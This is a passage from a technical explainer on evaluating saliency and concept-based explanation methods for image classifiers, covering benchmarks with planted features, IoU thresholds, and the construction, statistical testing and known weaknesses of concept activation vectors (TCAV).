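Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) had the highest model contrast score, followed closely by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad. For TCAV, Yang and Kim found a direction in the network's activations that separates scenes with dogs from scenes without objects, and used it to get a single score for each network. TCAV does not produce a map for each picture, so the other two measures do not apply to it. Across the ten commonality levels, TCAV's contrast also followed the fall in accuracy most closely, and Grad-CAM was again a close second. The guided backpropagation maps barely changed and kept showing the dog's edges.

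Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two measures. Most of the remaining methods gave the harmless patch a much higher score than the scenery in over 80% of the pictures. Yang and Kim took this result as a warning against multiplying maps by the input, as gradient times input and integrated gradients do.

The plain gradient did well on both of these measures but had a low model contrast score, which may be partly because the score depends on scale. If a method's average scores for the dog are 0.06 in one network and 0.01 in the other, its contrast is 0.05. A method with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.2, even though its averages are proportionally closer. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 does not solve this, because a speckled map with a few bright pixels still has a low average. Correlation with the fall in accuracy does not depend on scale, so it is better evidence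 that TCAV and Grad-CAM outperformed the other methods.

The third measure can also count a correct map as a false positive. Suppose one pixel of the patch adds 2 to the logit and another subtracts 2. The output stays the same even though both pixels affect it. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so a correct map would show the first pixel and fail the test.

### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

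If dogs always appear in front of a bamboo forest in the training pictures, a network may use either the dog or the forest to classify them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in a dataset from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a study of models with deliberate bugs. Each kind of animal in that dataset always appeared against its own kind of background. A network trained on these pictures was accurate with the background alone and with the animal alone, so there was no basis for requiring a correct map to highlight only the background.

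Zhou and colleagues also object that BAM verifies importance with pictures unlike the training data. The concern is fair, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the large falls in accuracy at low k. At k = 1.0 the classifier was trained only on scenes with a dog, yet it still recognized 93% of the bamboo forests without one.

To force a network to use the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues first make the existing features less useful. In a task with two classes, each picture keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. Without the planted feature, no classifier can then expect an accuracy above

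$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

They then add a feature, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. Any accuracy reliably above p* must come from that feature. With r = 0.5 and 200 test pictures, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is below 10⁻⁴³.

A network can also use the absence of a feature. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, an empty top edge identifies the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attributions anywhere a planted feature could have appeared, and criticize BAM for not accounting for absent features. At k = 0.9, for example, a picture without a dog can only belong to the tenth scene class.

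They used pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse and planted one of five artifacts: a blurred border, a darkened center, a stripe with altered colors, a noisy stripe or a watermark. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70% of these passed 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured the share of the total attribution that fell inside the planted region F:

$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

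where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. They expected nearly 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would get 40%. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The methods often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence.

A target of 100% is somewhat too strict, because a classifier can be highly accurate even if the rest of the picture affects the logit. Suppose the logit is 10m + b, where m is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and b is a number between −5 and 5 that depends on the bird. The classifier is always right, but when m = 1 and b = 5, the bird contributes a third of the logit, so a faithful map would put only 67% of the attribution on the watermark. But the methods also failed a weaker test, which was whether the artifact's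 share of the attribution rose as the networks trained and relied more on it. Only SHAP with the watermark showed this rise consistently.

### Questions about scenes and birds with removable parts

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a dataset in which the correct explanation depends on a question. Each picture shows 3 to 10 computer-generated shapes on a plain gray surface, and a network answers questions such as what color a certain object is. The dataset has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions with one target object each, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several objects. Two questions about the same picture can require different maps, so a method that traces every outline would do badly. This avoids the problem that Yona and Greenfeld saw in pictures with only one thing to highlight.

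The test also uses unaltered pictures and the original network. Arras and colleagues score each map by the share of its attribution that lies on the target objects, and by whether its highest-ranked pixels fall there. They compared ten methods and report that some of their conclusions contradict earlier studies. The design still assumes that a network uses only the target objects, but finding the one small cube may also require ruling out the other shapes.

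Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured the importance of an object's parts by removing them. They generated 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They trained the networks on 50,000 pictures, many of them showing birds with missing parts, so that a bird without a beak would be familiar at test time. If the remaining parts fit several species, they counted all of those species as correct during training.

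One of their tests removes each part in turn and compares the fall in the logit with the part's total attribution. Others check whether the parts a map marks as important are enough to identify the bird, and whether maps for two species highlight the right parts. The table gives the average of their scores for completeness, correctness and sensitivity to the class, where 1 is best. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

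| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Repeating the training changed the average by up to 0.039, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.85 means little. Grad-CAM's drop on the other two networks is much larger. Hesse and colleagues also found that taking absolute values of integrated gradients made the maps less sensitive to the class, which is another reason to keep the signs.

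Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance. On ResNet-50, the rank correlation between attribution and the fall in the logit was about 0.18 for integrated gradients and 0.10 for Grad-CAM. Some of this weakness may come from the test, which, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, treats each part as if the network processed it separately. If the beak and the tail each identify a species, removing either one may have little effect even though the network uses both.

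### Features that help without predicting the label

A feature can carry no information about the label on its own and still improve a classifier. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Suppose one pixel shows an object and has the value x₁ = z + d, where z is 1 or −1 depending on the label and d is the lighting. A background pixel shows only the lighting, so x₂ = d. The best classifier computes

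$$x_1 - x_2 = (z+d) - d = z$$

The second pixel is unrelated to the label, but the classifier needs it to cancel the lighting. The plain gradient scores the pixels 1 and −1. For z = 1 and d = 0.5, gradient times input scores them 1.5 and −0.5, and the second score grows in magnitude without limit as the light gets stronger.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced a benchmark of this kind. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for a case with two features and found that several methods cannot give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the test to nonlinear image problems, in which the positions of tetrominoes, the shapes from the game Tetris, determine the correct answer.

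These papers treat importance assigned to a suppressor as an error, but whether it is one depends on what the user wants to know. Someone debugging the classifier needs to know about the background pixel, because changing it alone changes the output. But a map that highlights a suppressor would mislead someone looking for signs of disease in a scan, because the suppressor by itself carries no information about the disease.

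The plain gradient suits the first user, and PatternAttribution suits the second. In the example, the output z is correlated with x₁ but not with x₂, so PatternAttribution gives them scores of z and 0. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether its ground truth is what the model uses or what predicts the label. The artificial features that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining had the same ambiguity, because most of them were suppressors.

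### Comparing a map with an outlined region

When researchers can't construct the data, they often compare maps with outlines of the object in real photographs. Intersection over union (IoU) does this by keeping only the pixels that score above a threshold τ. If A is the set of those pixels and G is the outlined region, then

$$\text{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|}$$

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, showed how much the threshold matters. The study compared seven methods on 500 pictures of skin lesions and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the methods.

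| Method | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at the lowest threshold and first at the highest, although its IoU is the same at every threshold. Aksoy proposes using the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, from 0.05 to 0.95, which puts XRAI first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. LIME's area is lower than its constant IoU only because the thresholds span 0.9 instead of 1.

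The area does not depend on a single threshold, but it still depends on how a method spreads its scores. If two object pixels score 1 and 0.6 and the background scores 0, the overlap at a threshold of 0.5 is perfect. Squaring the scores turns 0.6 into 0.36 and halves that overlap without changing the order of the pixels. An outline also shows only where the lesion is, but the classifier may use the lesion's surroundings, as with the butterfly on the leaf. Arras and colleagues add that a classifier may use only part of an object, and that IoU penalizes a map for showing this.

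Edited images seem to provide a better ground truth, because researchers know which region they asked the software to change. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used edited marketplace review photographs to test maps for a detector of AI-generated images. They first blurred the areas each map highlighted in 200 edited pictures and measured how far the detector's score fell. Of 15 explanation methods, 12 beat a random map, and the other three were variants of Grad-CAM.

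They then compared the maps with the edited regions. Their best map had an average precision of 0.466, but a fixed blob in the center of the picture, which uses neither the photograph nor the detector, got 0.462. A random map got 0.170. The brightest pixel of the photograph's edge map fell inside the edit more often than that of any method that gave a usable map for every picture. A map can therefore get a high overlap score because of where people tend to make edits.

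The regions treated as the right explanation also did not always match the actual edits. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region, compared with about 1% or less for the other two. The detector recognized only 75 of the 200 pictures as fake, so it may not have relied on the edit at all in the others. Kuturin and colleagues found no map better than a random one for an earlier detector that classified 96 of 100 edited pictures as real.

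### Whether the results carry over to natural images

Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM does not guarantee correct maps for natural photographs. They argue that BAM is still useful as an easy test, since a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. FunnyBirds gives some reason to doubt this. On ResNet-50, the architecture BAM used, Grad-CAM did better than integrated gradients on BAM but much worse on the cartoon birds, so a ranking from one artificial dataset may not hold for another. One reason may be that BAM's objects fill a large part of the picture, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse blobs, while a beak or an eye is small. Another may be that the two benchmarks use different scores.

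Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured bird parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This suggests that the simple drawing style is not the main limitation. Unlike these images, natural photographs contain many overlapping cues that nobody has listed. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their test together with benchmarks on natural images.

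Zhou and colleagues suggest that the artificial test should resemble the intended use. Before examining a real model, developers would train another one that must use a known feature, and check whether the saliency method finds it. A hospital worried about tags on its X-rays could add tags to its own images, reassign the labels and train the same architecture. The test and the real case would share images, architecture and the suspected feature. The test would not cover artifacts that nobody had thought of, and those may be the hardest to see. In the bird experiments, SHAP found larger watermarks more reliably, and no method worked dependably on faint artifacts.

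## Testing with concept activation vectors

Even with an accurate saliency map, the reader has to work out what the bright pixels have in common. Been Kim's slides for *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* illustrate this with a correctly classified photograph of a person at a cash machine. A user might want to know whether the person mattered to the prediction, whether the person's glasses mattered more than the paper, and whether the same is true of other cash machine pictures. A saliency map can't show this directly, because "glasses" is neither an input to the network nor a fixed set of pixels.

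Kim, Martin Wattenberg and five colleagues at Google Brain therefore let users define a concept by collecting pictures of it. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures whether a class's logit would rise if the network's activations moved slightly toward those of the example pictures. Each score covers a whole class instead of a single photograph. TCAV doesn't require retraining the network or labeling the concept in its training data. The team presented it in 2018 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Martin (2019) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentioned TCAV in a 2019 keynote as a step toward identifying biased systems.

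### From example pictures to a score

To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped pictures. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
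5. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra logit changes as the layer's activations move along the CAV.
6. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the logit rises. This is the TCAV score.

The sets of concept examples can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures of each concept to study the class "dumbbell". *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection tool LIT, recommends at least 15 examples.

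Suppose the layer has only two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the boundary is the line 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 1. For a picture with activations (2, 1), the left side of the equation is 2.0, so the picture falls on the striped side of the boundary, while a picture with activations (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.7 and falls on the other side. The CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

Write f(x) for the layer's activations on picture x, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class logit. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the directional derivative

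$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h\big(f(x)+\varepsilon v\big)-h\big(f(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

and the TCAV score for a set X of pictures from the class is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } X \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures in } X}$$

For five zebra pictures, the calculation might look like this:

| Picture | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) |
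|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that moving toward the concept raises the logit for almost every picture. A score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score around 0.5 means that there is no consistent effect.

*$\alpha$-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a network encoding a concept, which the accuracy of the linear classifier measures, and using that concept for a prediction, which the sensitivities measure. A network could represent color clearly and still ignore it when identifying zebras.

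Accuracy has to be measured on pictures that the linear classifier did not train on. A layer with 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells has 100,352 activations, and with that many, a linear classifier can almost always separate 100 pictures perfectly, even if they are split into two groups at random. On held-out pictures, Kim and colleagues found high accuracy for simple concepts such as colors throughout the network, while accuracy for people and objects rose in the higher layers. They treat these figures as lower bounds, and a layer may indeed represent a concept in a way that no linear classifier can detect.

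### What counting signs leaves out

The mean sensitivity in the table is 0.52. If the third gradient were (20, −20), its sensitivity would be −4 and the mean would drop to −0.24, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8. Dividing all five gradients by 1,000 would not change the score either. Because the score counts only signs, one extreme picture cannot dominate it, but it measures only how widespread an effect is, not how large.

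TCAV scores are easy to misread. LIT's tutorial shows each score as a bar and describes a larger bar as greater influence, but a larger bar means that more examples respond in the same direction. *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation for another software library, Captum, describes a score based on magnitude as well as the sign count.

Schnoor and colleagues point out that TCAV also counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one. TCAV relies on the plain gradient, so saturation affects it too. If a zebra's stripes have already raised the logit as far as they can, the picture counts against the concept even though the stripes were decisive. Sensitivities close to zero can change sign when the CAV changes slightly, which is one source of the instability that later work found.

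### Testing whether a score could be chance

The procedure returns a vector for any two sets of pictures, including two random ones, and a meaningless vector can get an extreme score. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for every zebra picture. A vector then scores 1 if its first entry is positive and 0 if it is negative. Random vectors average 0.5, although each one scores either 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures and a fresh set of random pictures each time. They then apply a t-test to the resulting scores. If n runs have a mean score of T̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

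$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A large positive or negative value gives a small p-value, the probability of a mean at least this far from 0.5 if the true mean were 0.5. The method also uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. Without it, a user who tests ten irrelevant concepts at a threshold of 0.05 has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces that chance to about 5%.

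The test guards against scores that depend on a single choice of random pictures. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. A textbook chapter, *Detecting Concepts*, reports that "dotted" also failed the test for Inception V3, with only ten random sets of 50 pictures.

A concept can be statistically significant but unimportant, especially when the test uses many runs. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) argue that the variance of the average score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, and their experiments support this. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean has to differ from 0.5 by about 0.07 to be significant at the 0.05 level with 10 runs, but by only 0.009 with 500. A concept with a mean score of 0.51 could therefore pass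 with 500 runs, even though moving toward it raises the logit for barely more than half of the pictures.

A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept pictures, so the 500 runs show only that the result doesn't depend on which random pictures were used. Suppose the "concept" is 50 unrelated photographs that happen to include many outdoor scenes. All 500 vectors will lean toward outdoor scenes, and the scores might average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. This gives t = 22, which is highly significant even though the concept is meaningless.

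*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts considered, because the test underestimates how much meaningless vectors vary. The paper proposes a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "random" among the pictures, trains a vector on each shuffled set and compares the real vector with the resulting vectors. This test produced no false positives on the same concepts.

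People also run the original test in different ways. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with those of vectors that separate one random set from another. It uses 30 runs and a threshold of 0.01, and finds that the random scores often average very close to 0.5. The usage example in the code for *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* runs only 2 random experiments, far too few to estimate how much a score varies. To interpret a published TCAV score, a reader therefore needs to know the number of runs and what the researchers compared the score with.

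A set of meaningless pictures can pass TCAV's test, and so can a set whose pictures share something besides the intended concept. A concept that the network represents in a complicated way may fail. The test therefore doesn't support the claim in Kim's slides that TCAV measures a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it".

### Comparing two concepts directly

Related concepts often have similar vectors. Striped and dotted pictures, for example, both have a regular texture that random pictures lack. Suppose the first unit responds to any texture, and the vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "striped" and (0.8, −0.6) for "dotted". If the gradient for a zebra picture is (1, 0.2), the sensitivities are 0.92 and 0.68. Both are positive, and if the same is true for every zebra picture, both concepts score 1.

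A relative CAV separates the two concepts. The user trains the linear classifier to distinguish striped pictures from dotted ones, with no random pictures. In the example, the resulting vector points along the second unit, (0, 1), because they differ only in that unit. The sensitivity is 0.2, so moving from dots toward stripes raises the logit. With three or more concepts, the user can train a classifier for each one against all the others combined.

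A concept can have a high relative score even if it lowers the class's logit. With a gradient of (−1, 0.2), the sensitivities to stripes and dots are −0.68 and −0.92, so both lower the logit. The relative sensitivity to stripes is still positive, at 0.2, because stripes lower the logit less than dots do.

The comparison is cleanest when the two sets differ only in the concept being tested. LIT's tutorial takes movie review sentences that contain "actor", replaces the word with "actress" in a copy of each, and trains a relative vector on the two sets. The result for a classifier of positive and negative reviews was not significant, and the tutorial concludes that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the choice of word. That is a reasonable first impression, but the test may miss an effect that is small or that raises the score of some sentences and lowers that of others.

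### Fire engines, dumbbells and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied relative vectors to every layer of GoogLeNet and to the last three layers of Inception V3. Some high scores matched common sense, and others pointed to associations the networks had learned from their training images.

| Class | Concept with a high score | How it compares with expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | Red | Matches common sense |
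| Zebra | Striped | Matches common sense |
| Dogsled | Siberian husky | Matches common sense |
| Dumbbell | Arms | Matches an earlier computer-generated picture |
| Ping-pong ball | One particular race | Matches an earlier study |
| Apron | Female | Suggests a gender bias |

The picture behind the dumbbell entry came from DeepDream, a Google program that alters an image to increase activity in chosen parts of a network. The picture showed what the network associated with dumbbells, and it included an arm holding the dumbbell. TCAV measured this association, and "arms" scored higher than the other concepts.

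Stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while the race concept had a stronger effect closer to the output. This fits the usual view that networks detect textures first and more complex features in later layers.

The first three results are weak evidence that TCAV is accurate. Anyone would expect red to matter for fire engines, so even a faulty method would look convincing if it gave "red" a high score. The apron result is more useful because it gives a developer something to investigate. It shows that activations typical of the pictures of women make the network more likely to answer "apron". It does not show how many mistakes this causes, or whether the network is responding to the women themselves or to something else those pictures share. A developer could find out by counting the women in the training pictures and retraining on a balanced set, as Selvaraju and colleagues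 did for doctors and nurses.

The researchers also tried TCAV on pictures made to fool a network. They altered a noise image and a photograph without a zebra until the network labeled them "zebra" with 100% and 99% confidence. The concept scores for these pictures had a different distribution from those for real zebras. A monitoring system might use such differences to flag suspicious pictures, though the researchers acknowledge that this may not be a sufficient defense.

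### Captions as ground truth

To test TCAV on a problem where they roughly knew the right answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture. The noise level p was the probability that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption, so no captions were replaced at p = 0 and 30% were replaced at p = 0.3. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

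They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions and took high accuracy as a sign that the network relied on the picture. For TCAV, they trained one vector on pictures of each class and another on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the score for the picture concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption, and the two measures rose together as the noise increased.

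The caption experiment is better evidence than the fire engine example, because the cucumber networks differed in a way that accurate scores had to reflect. Yang and Kim's later benchmark with pasted objects also supports TCAV, which tracked the fall in accuracy most closely. But the caption experiment covers only four networks and three classes, and its concepts are unusually easy to separate.

The ground truth is also only approximate, as Kim and colleagues say. A network may use both the picture and the caption and still be accurate when one is missing, as with the beak and tail of the cartoon birds. Testing the networks on captions without pictures would have helped to detect this.

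### What 50 people read from the maps

The team used two of the same networks, those with 0% and 100% caption noise, to test whether saliency maps show people which concept matters more. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw maps for only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

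The maps conveyed the more important concept 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. Whenever one of the two methods led them to the right answer, the other did not. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

If all 50 workers finished their six tasks, they made 300 judgments, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The true rate could then be as high as 58%, and the margin is wider if answers from the same worker tend to be similar. Even 58% would be a poor result for a tool that people use to find out what a classifier relies on.

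The result doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread them. A printed caption has sharp edges and strong contrast, so it may stand out in a map even when its scores add up to little. For the network with 0% noise, the caption always matched the class, so the network may have used it along with the picture. If so, workers who rated the caption as more important were perhaps less mistaken than the ground truth implies. The case against the maps is stronger for the network with 100% noise, where the caption didn't help predict the label and workers looking at cabs still saw no difference.

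The study also did not directly compare the two kinds of explanation, because the workers never saw TCAV scores. The researchers compared those scores with the ground truth themselves. The study left out Grad-CAM, whose coarse blobs might have made it easier for workers to choose between a picture and the caption below it.

### Grading eye disease

The medical test concerned diabetic retinopathy, treatable damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the same grade on signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. Kim and colleagues therefore used these signs as concepts and consulted a medical expert about the results.

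For level 4, where the network was accurate, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign they don't. For level 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also for a broader aneurysm concept (labeled HMA) that is more typical of level 2. This fits the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to make the network give that concept less weight at level 1.

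This shows how concept scores can help an expert form a hypothesis about a network's errors. The team didn't report changing the network to see whether the errors went away, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. Agreement with doctors is also limited evidence of sound reasoning. One of the signs in the level 4 test was scarring from laser treatment, which means a doctor has already found and treated the disease. A network that relied heavily on such scars might do worse on patients who had never been treated.

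Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the test with public data and a new network. For each sign of the disease, they used 45 images with the sign and 20 different sets of 45 without it. They balanced the other signs between the two groups to make the vector less likely to reflect them. Cropping the images to the area around the sign made no significant difference.

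Their scores mostly agreed with the official grading criteria. Microaneurysms ranked highest at level 1, and the growth of new blood vessels ranked highest at level 4. The exception was level 2, where the top concept was a blood vessel abnormality that doctors associate mainly with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several level 2 pictures did contain this abnormality, and that the network had graded several level 3 pictures as level 2.

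Both studies count agreement with medical knowledge as a success for TCAV and attribute disagreement to the network or the data. Each explanation is reasonable, but if both outcomes support the method, the comparison can't reveal when TCAV is wrong. To find that out, researchers would need to know in advance how the network uses each sign, as in the caption experiment. Storås and Sundgaard name feedback from ophthalmologists as the next step. This would show whether the scores are useful to doctors, but not whether the scores describe the network correctly.

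## How far concept activation vectors can be trusted

TCAV assumes that the choice of random pictures matters little, that the vector points toward the concept and nothing else, and that a positive sensitivity means the network uses the concept. Researchers later found exceptions to each assumption and proposed fixes for most of them.

### The sample of random pictures

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one set of random pictures may give a TCAV score of 0.7 and the next 0.5. They measured the concept activation vector's variability by summing the variances of its entries. They proved that, for a fixed set of concept pictures, this sum falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, provided the vector approaches a fixed limit as N grows. Their experiments, with 10 to 300 random examples, showed the same pattern for images, tables, text, and images paired with text.

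The TCAV score often doesn't settle in the same way, because sensitivities near zero can keep changing sign. Suppose four of five zebra pictures have clearly positive sensitivities, and the gradient for the fifth is at right angles to the limiting vector. Every actual vector is slightly off the limit, so the fifth sensitivity is positive about half the time. The score is 0.8 or 1, with a variance of 0.01, whether N is 50 or 50,000. The sign of a small but nonzero sensitivity does settle eventually, though perhaps only at a larger N than anyone uses.

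Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise anyone who needs the vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a network, to use as many random pictures as possible in one run. For the score, they advise dividing the pictures among several runs and averaging the results. Neither approach would reveal whether a stable vector is wrong.

### Disagreement between layers

A user has to choose a layer, and the result can depend on which one. *Explaining Explainability* calls two vectors for the same concept consistent if adding the first to an earlier layer's activations has the same effect on a later layer as adding the second there directly, for every picture. This almost never happens in a nonlinear network. Suppose the later activation is ReLU(a) and the concept vector adds 1 to a. The later activation rises by 1 if a starts at 2, by 0.5 if it starts at −0.5, and not at all if it starts at −3,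 so no single vector in the later layer can match all three changes.

The researchers also took the vector for "striped" in one layer of a ResNet-50 network and used gradient descent to find the vector in a later layer that came closest to having the same effect. Some mismatch always remained, although the ordinary "striped" vectors for the two layers matched better than random ones did.

TCAV scores can contradict each other across layers. The team built a dataset called Elements, made of simple drawn objects whose color, shape and texture they control. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, though the linear classifiers recognized shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. For ImageNet's tigers and leopards, stripes mattered in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

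To find out how common such conflicts are, the team calculated

$$S = |2p - 1|$$

where p is the share of layers in which the concept scores higher than random vectors do. S is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Most results were therefore fairly consistent, but 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results scored 0.5 or less. The paper recommends testing several layers. Users should also report all of them, since someone who picks a layer after seeing the scores can often pick the answer too.

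### Concepts that occur together

A vector for "red" may also point toward other features that red objects share. The Elements team trained one network on pictures in which every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. Both had to recognize striped triangles, whatever their color. Only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers of the first network, while "red" did too in the second.

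The team argues that the second network doesn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise the logit a little. Recoloring the triangles and measuring the change in the logit would show whether it does.

The proposed check is to calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors for different concepts. When red and triangles appeared only together, their vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. The vectors for mutually exclusive colors had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". Users can detect entangled concepts this way, but the check doesn't separate them.

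A concept activation vector can also encode position. In a convolutional layer, each entry of the vector belongs to a cell of the layer's spatial grid, so a user can plot the length of the vector's part in each cell. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the plot is bright on the left and nearly blank on the right, and the vector represents "stripes on the left". When the researchers used such vectors to test a network on the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right side often did not differ significantly from random ones.

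### The direction of the vector

The vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary is the direction that best separates two groups of activations, but this may differ from the direction in which the concept changes them. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to noise that affects several units at once.

Suppose a layer has two units, and adding stripes to a picture raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. The concept direction is then (1, 0). Both units also respond to lighting, so their activations vary together within each group, with the covariance matrix

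$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second unit is a suppressor variable, which a classifier can use to cancel some of the lighting. If the noise is normal, the best linear classifier has the direction

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The combinations (1, 0) and (1, −0.5) both put the averages of the two groups 1 apart. The variance within each group is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.75 for (1, −0.5), so (1, −0.5) separates the groups better, but it is 27 degrees away from the concept direction.

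This error can reverse a TCAV score. If the logit is a₁ + 3a₂, its gradient is (1, 3) for every picture. Moving along the concept direction raises the logit by 1 per step, but moving along the classifier's vector, (1, −0.5), lowers it by 0.5. The TCAV score should therefore be 1, but the classifier's vector gives 0.

A concept activation vector also depends on the scale of each unit's activations. Multiplying one unit's activations by 1,000 makes the concept's effect on that unit 1,000 times larger, but it makes the unit's weight in an unpenalized logistic classifier 1,000 times smaller. The vector's direction therefore moves further from the concept's direction unless the user normalizes the activations first.

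Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based vectors, which use the same idea as PatternAttribution. Let t be 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others, and let a be the activations. Then

$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a, t)}{\text{var}(t)} = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is (1, 0) in the example. Martin had proposed the same difference of means in 2019. Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation.

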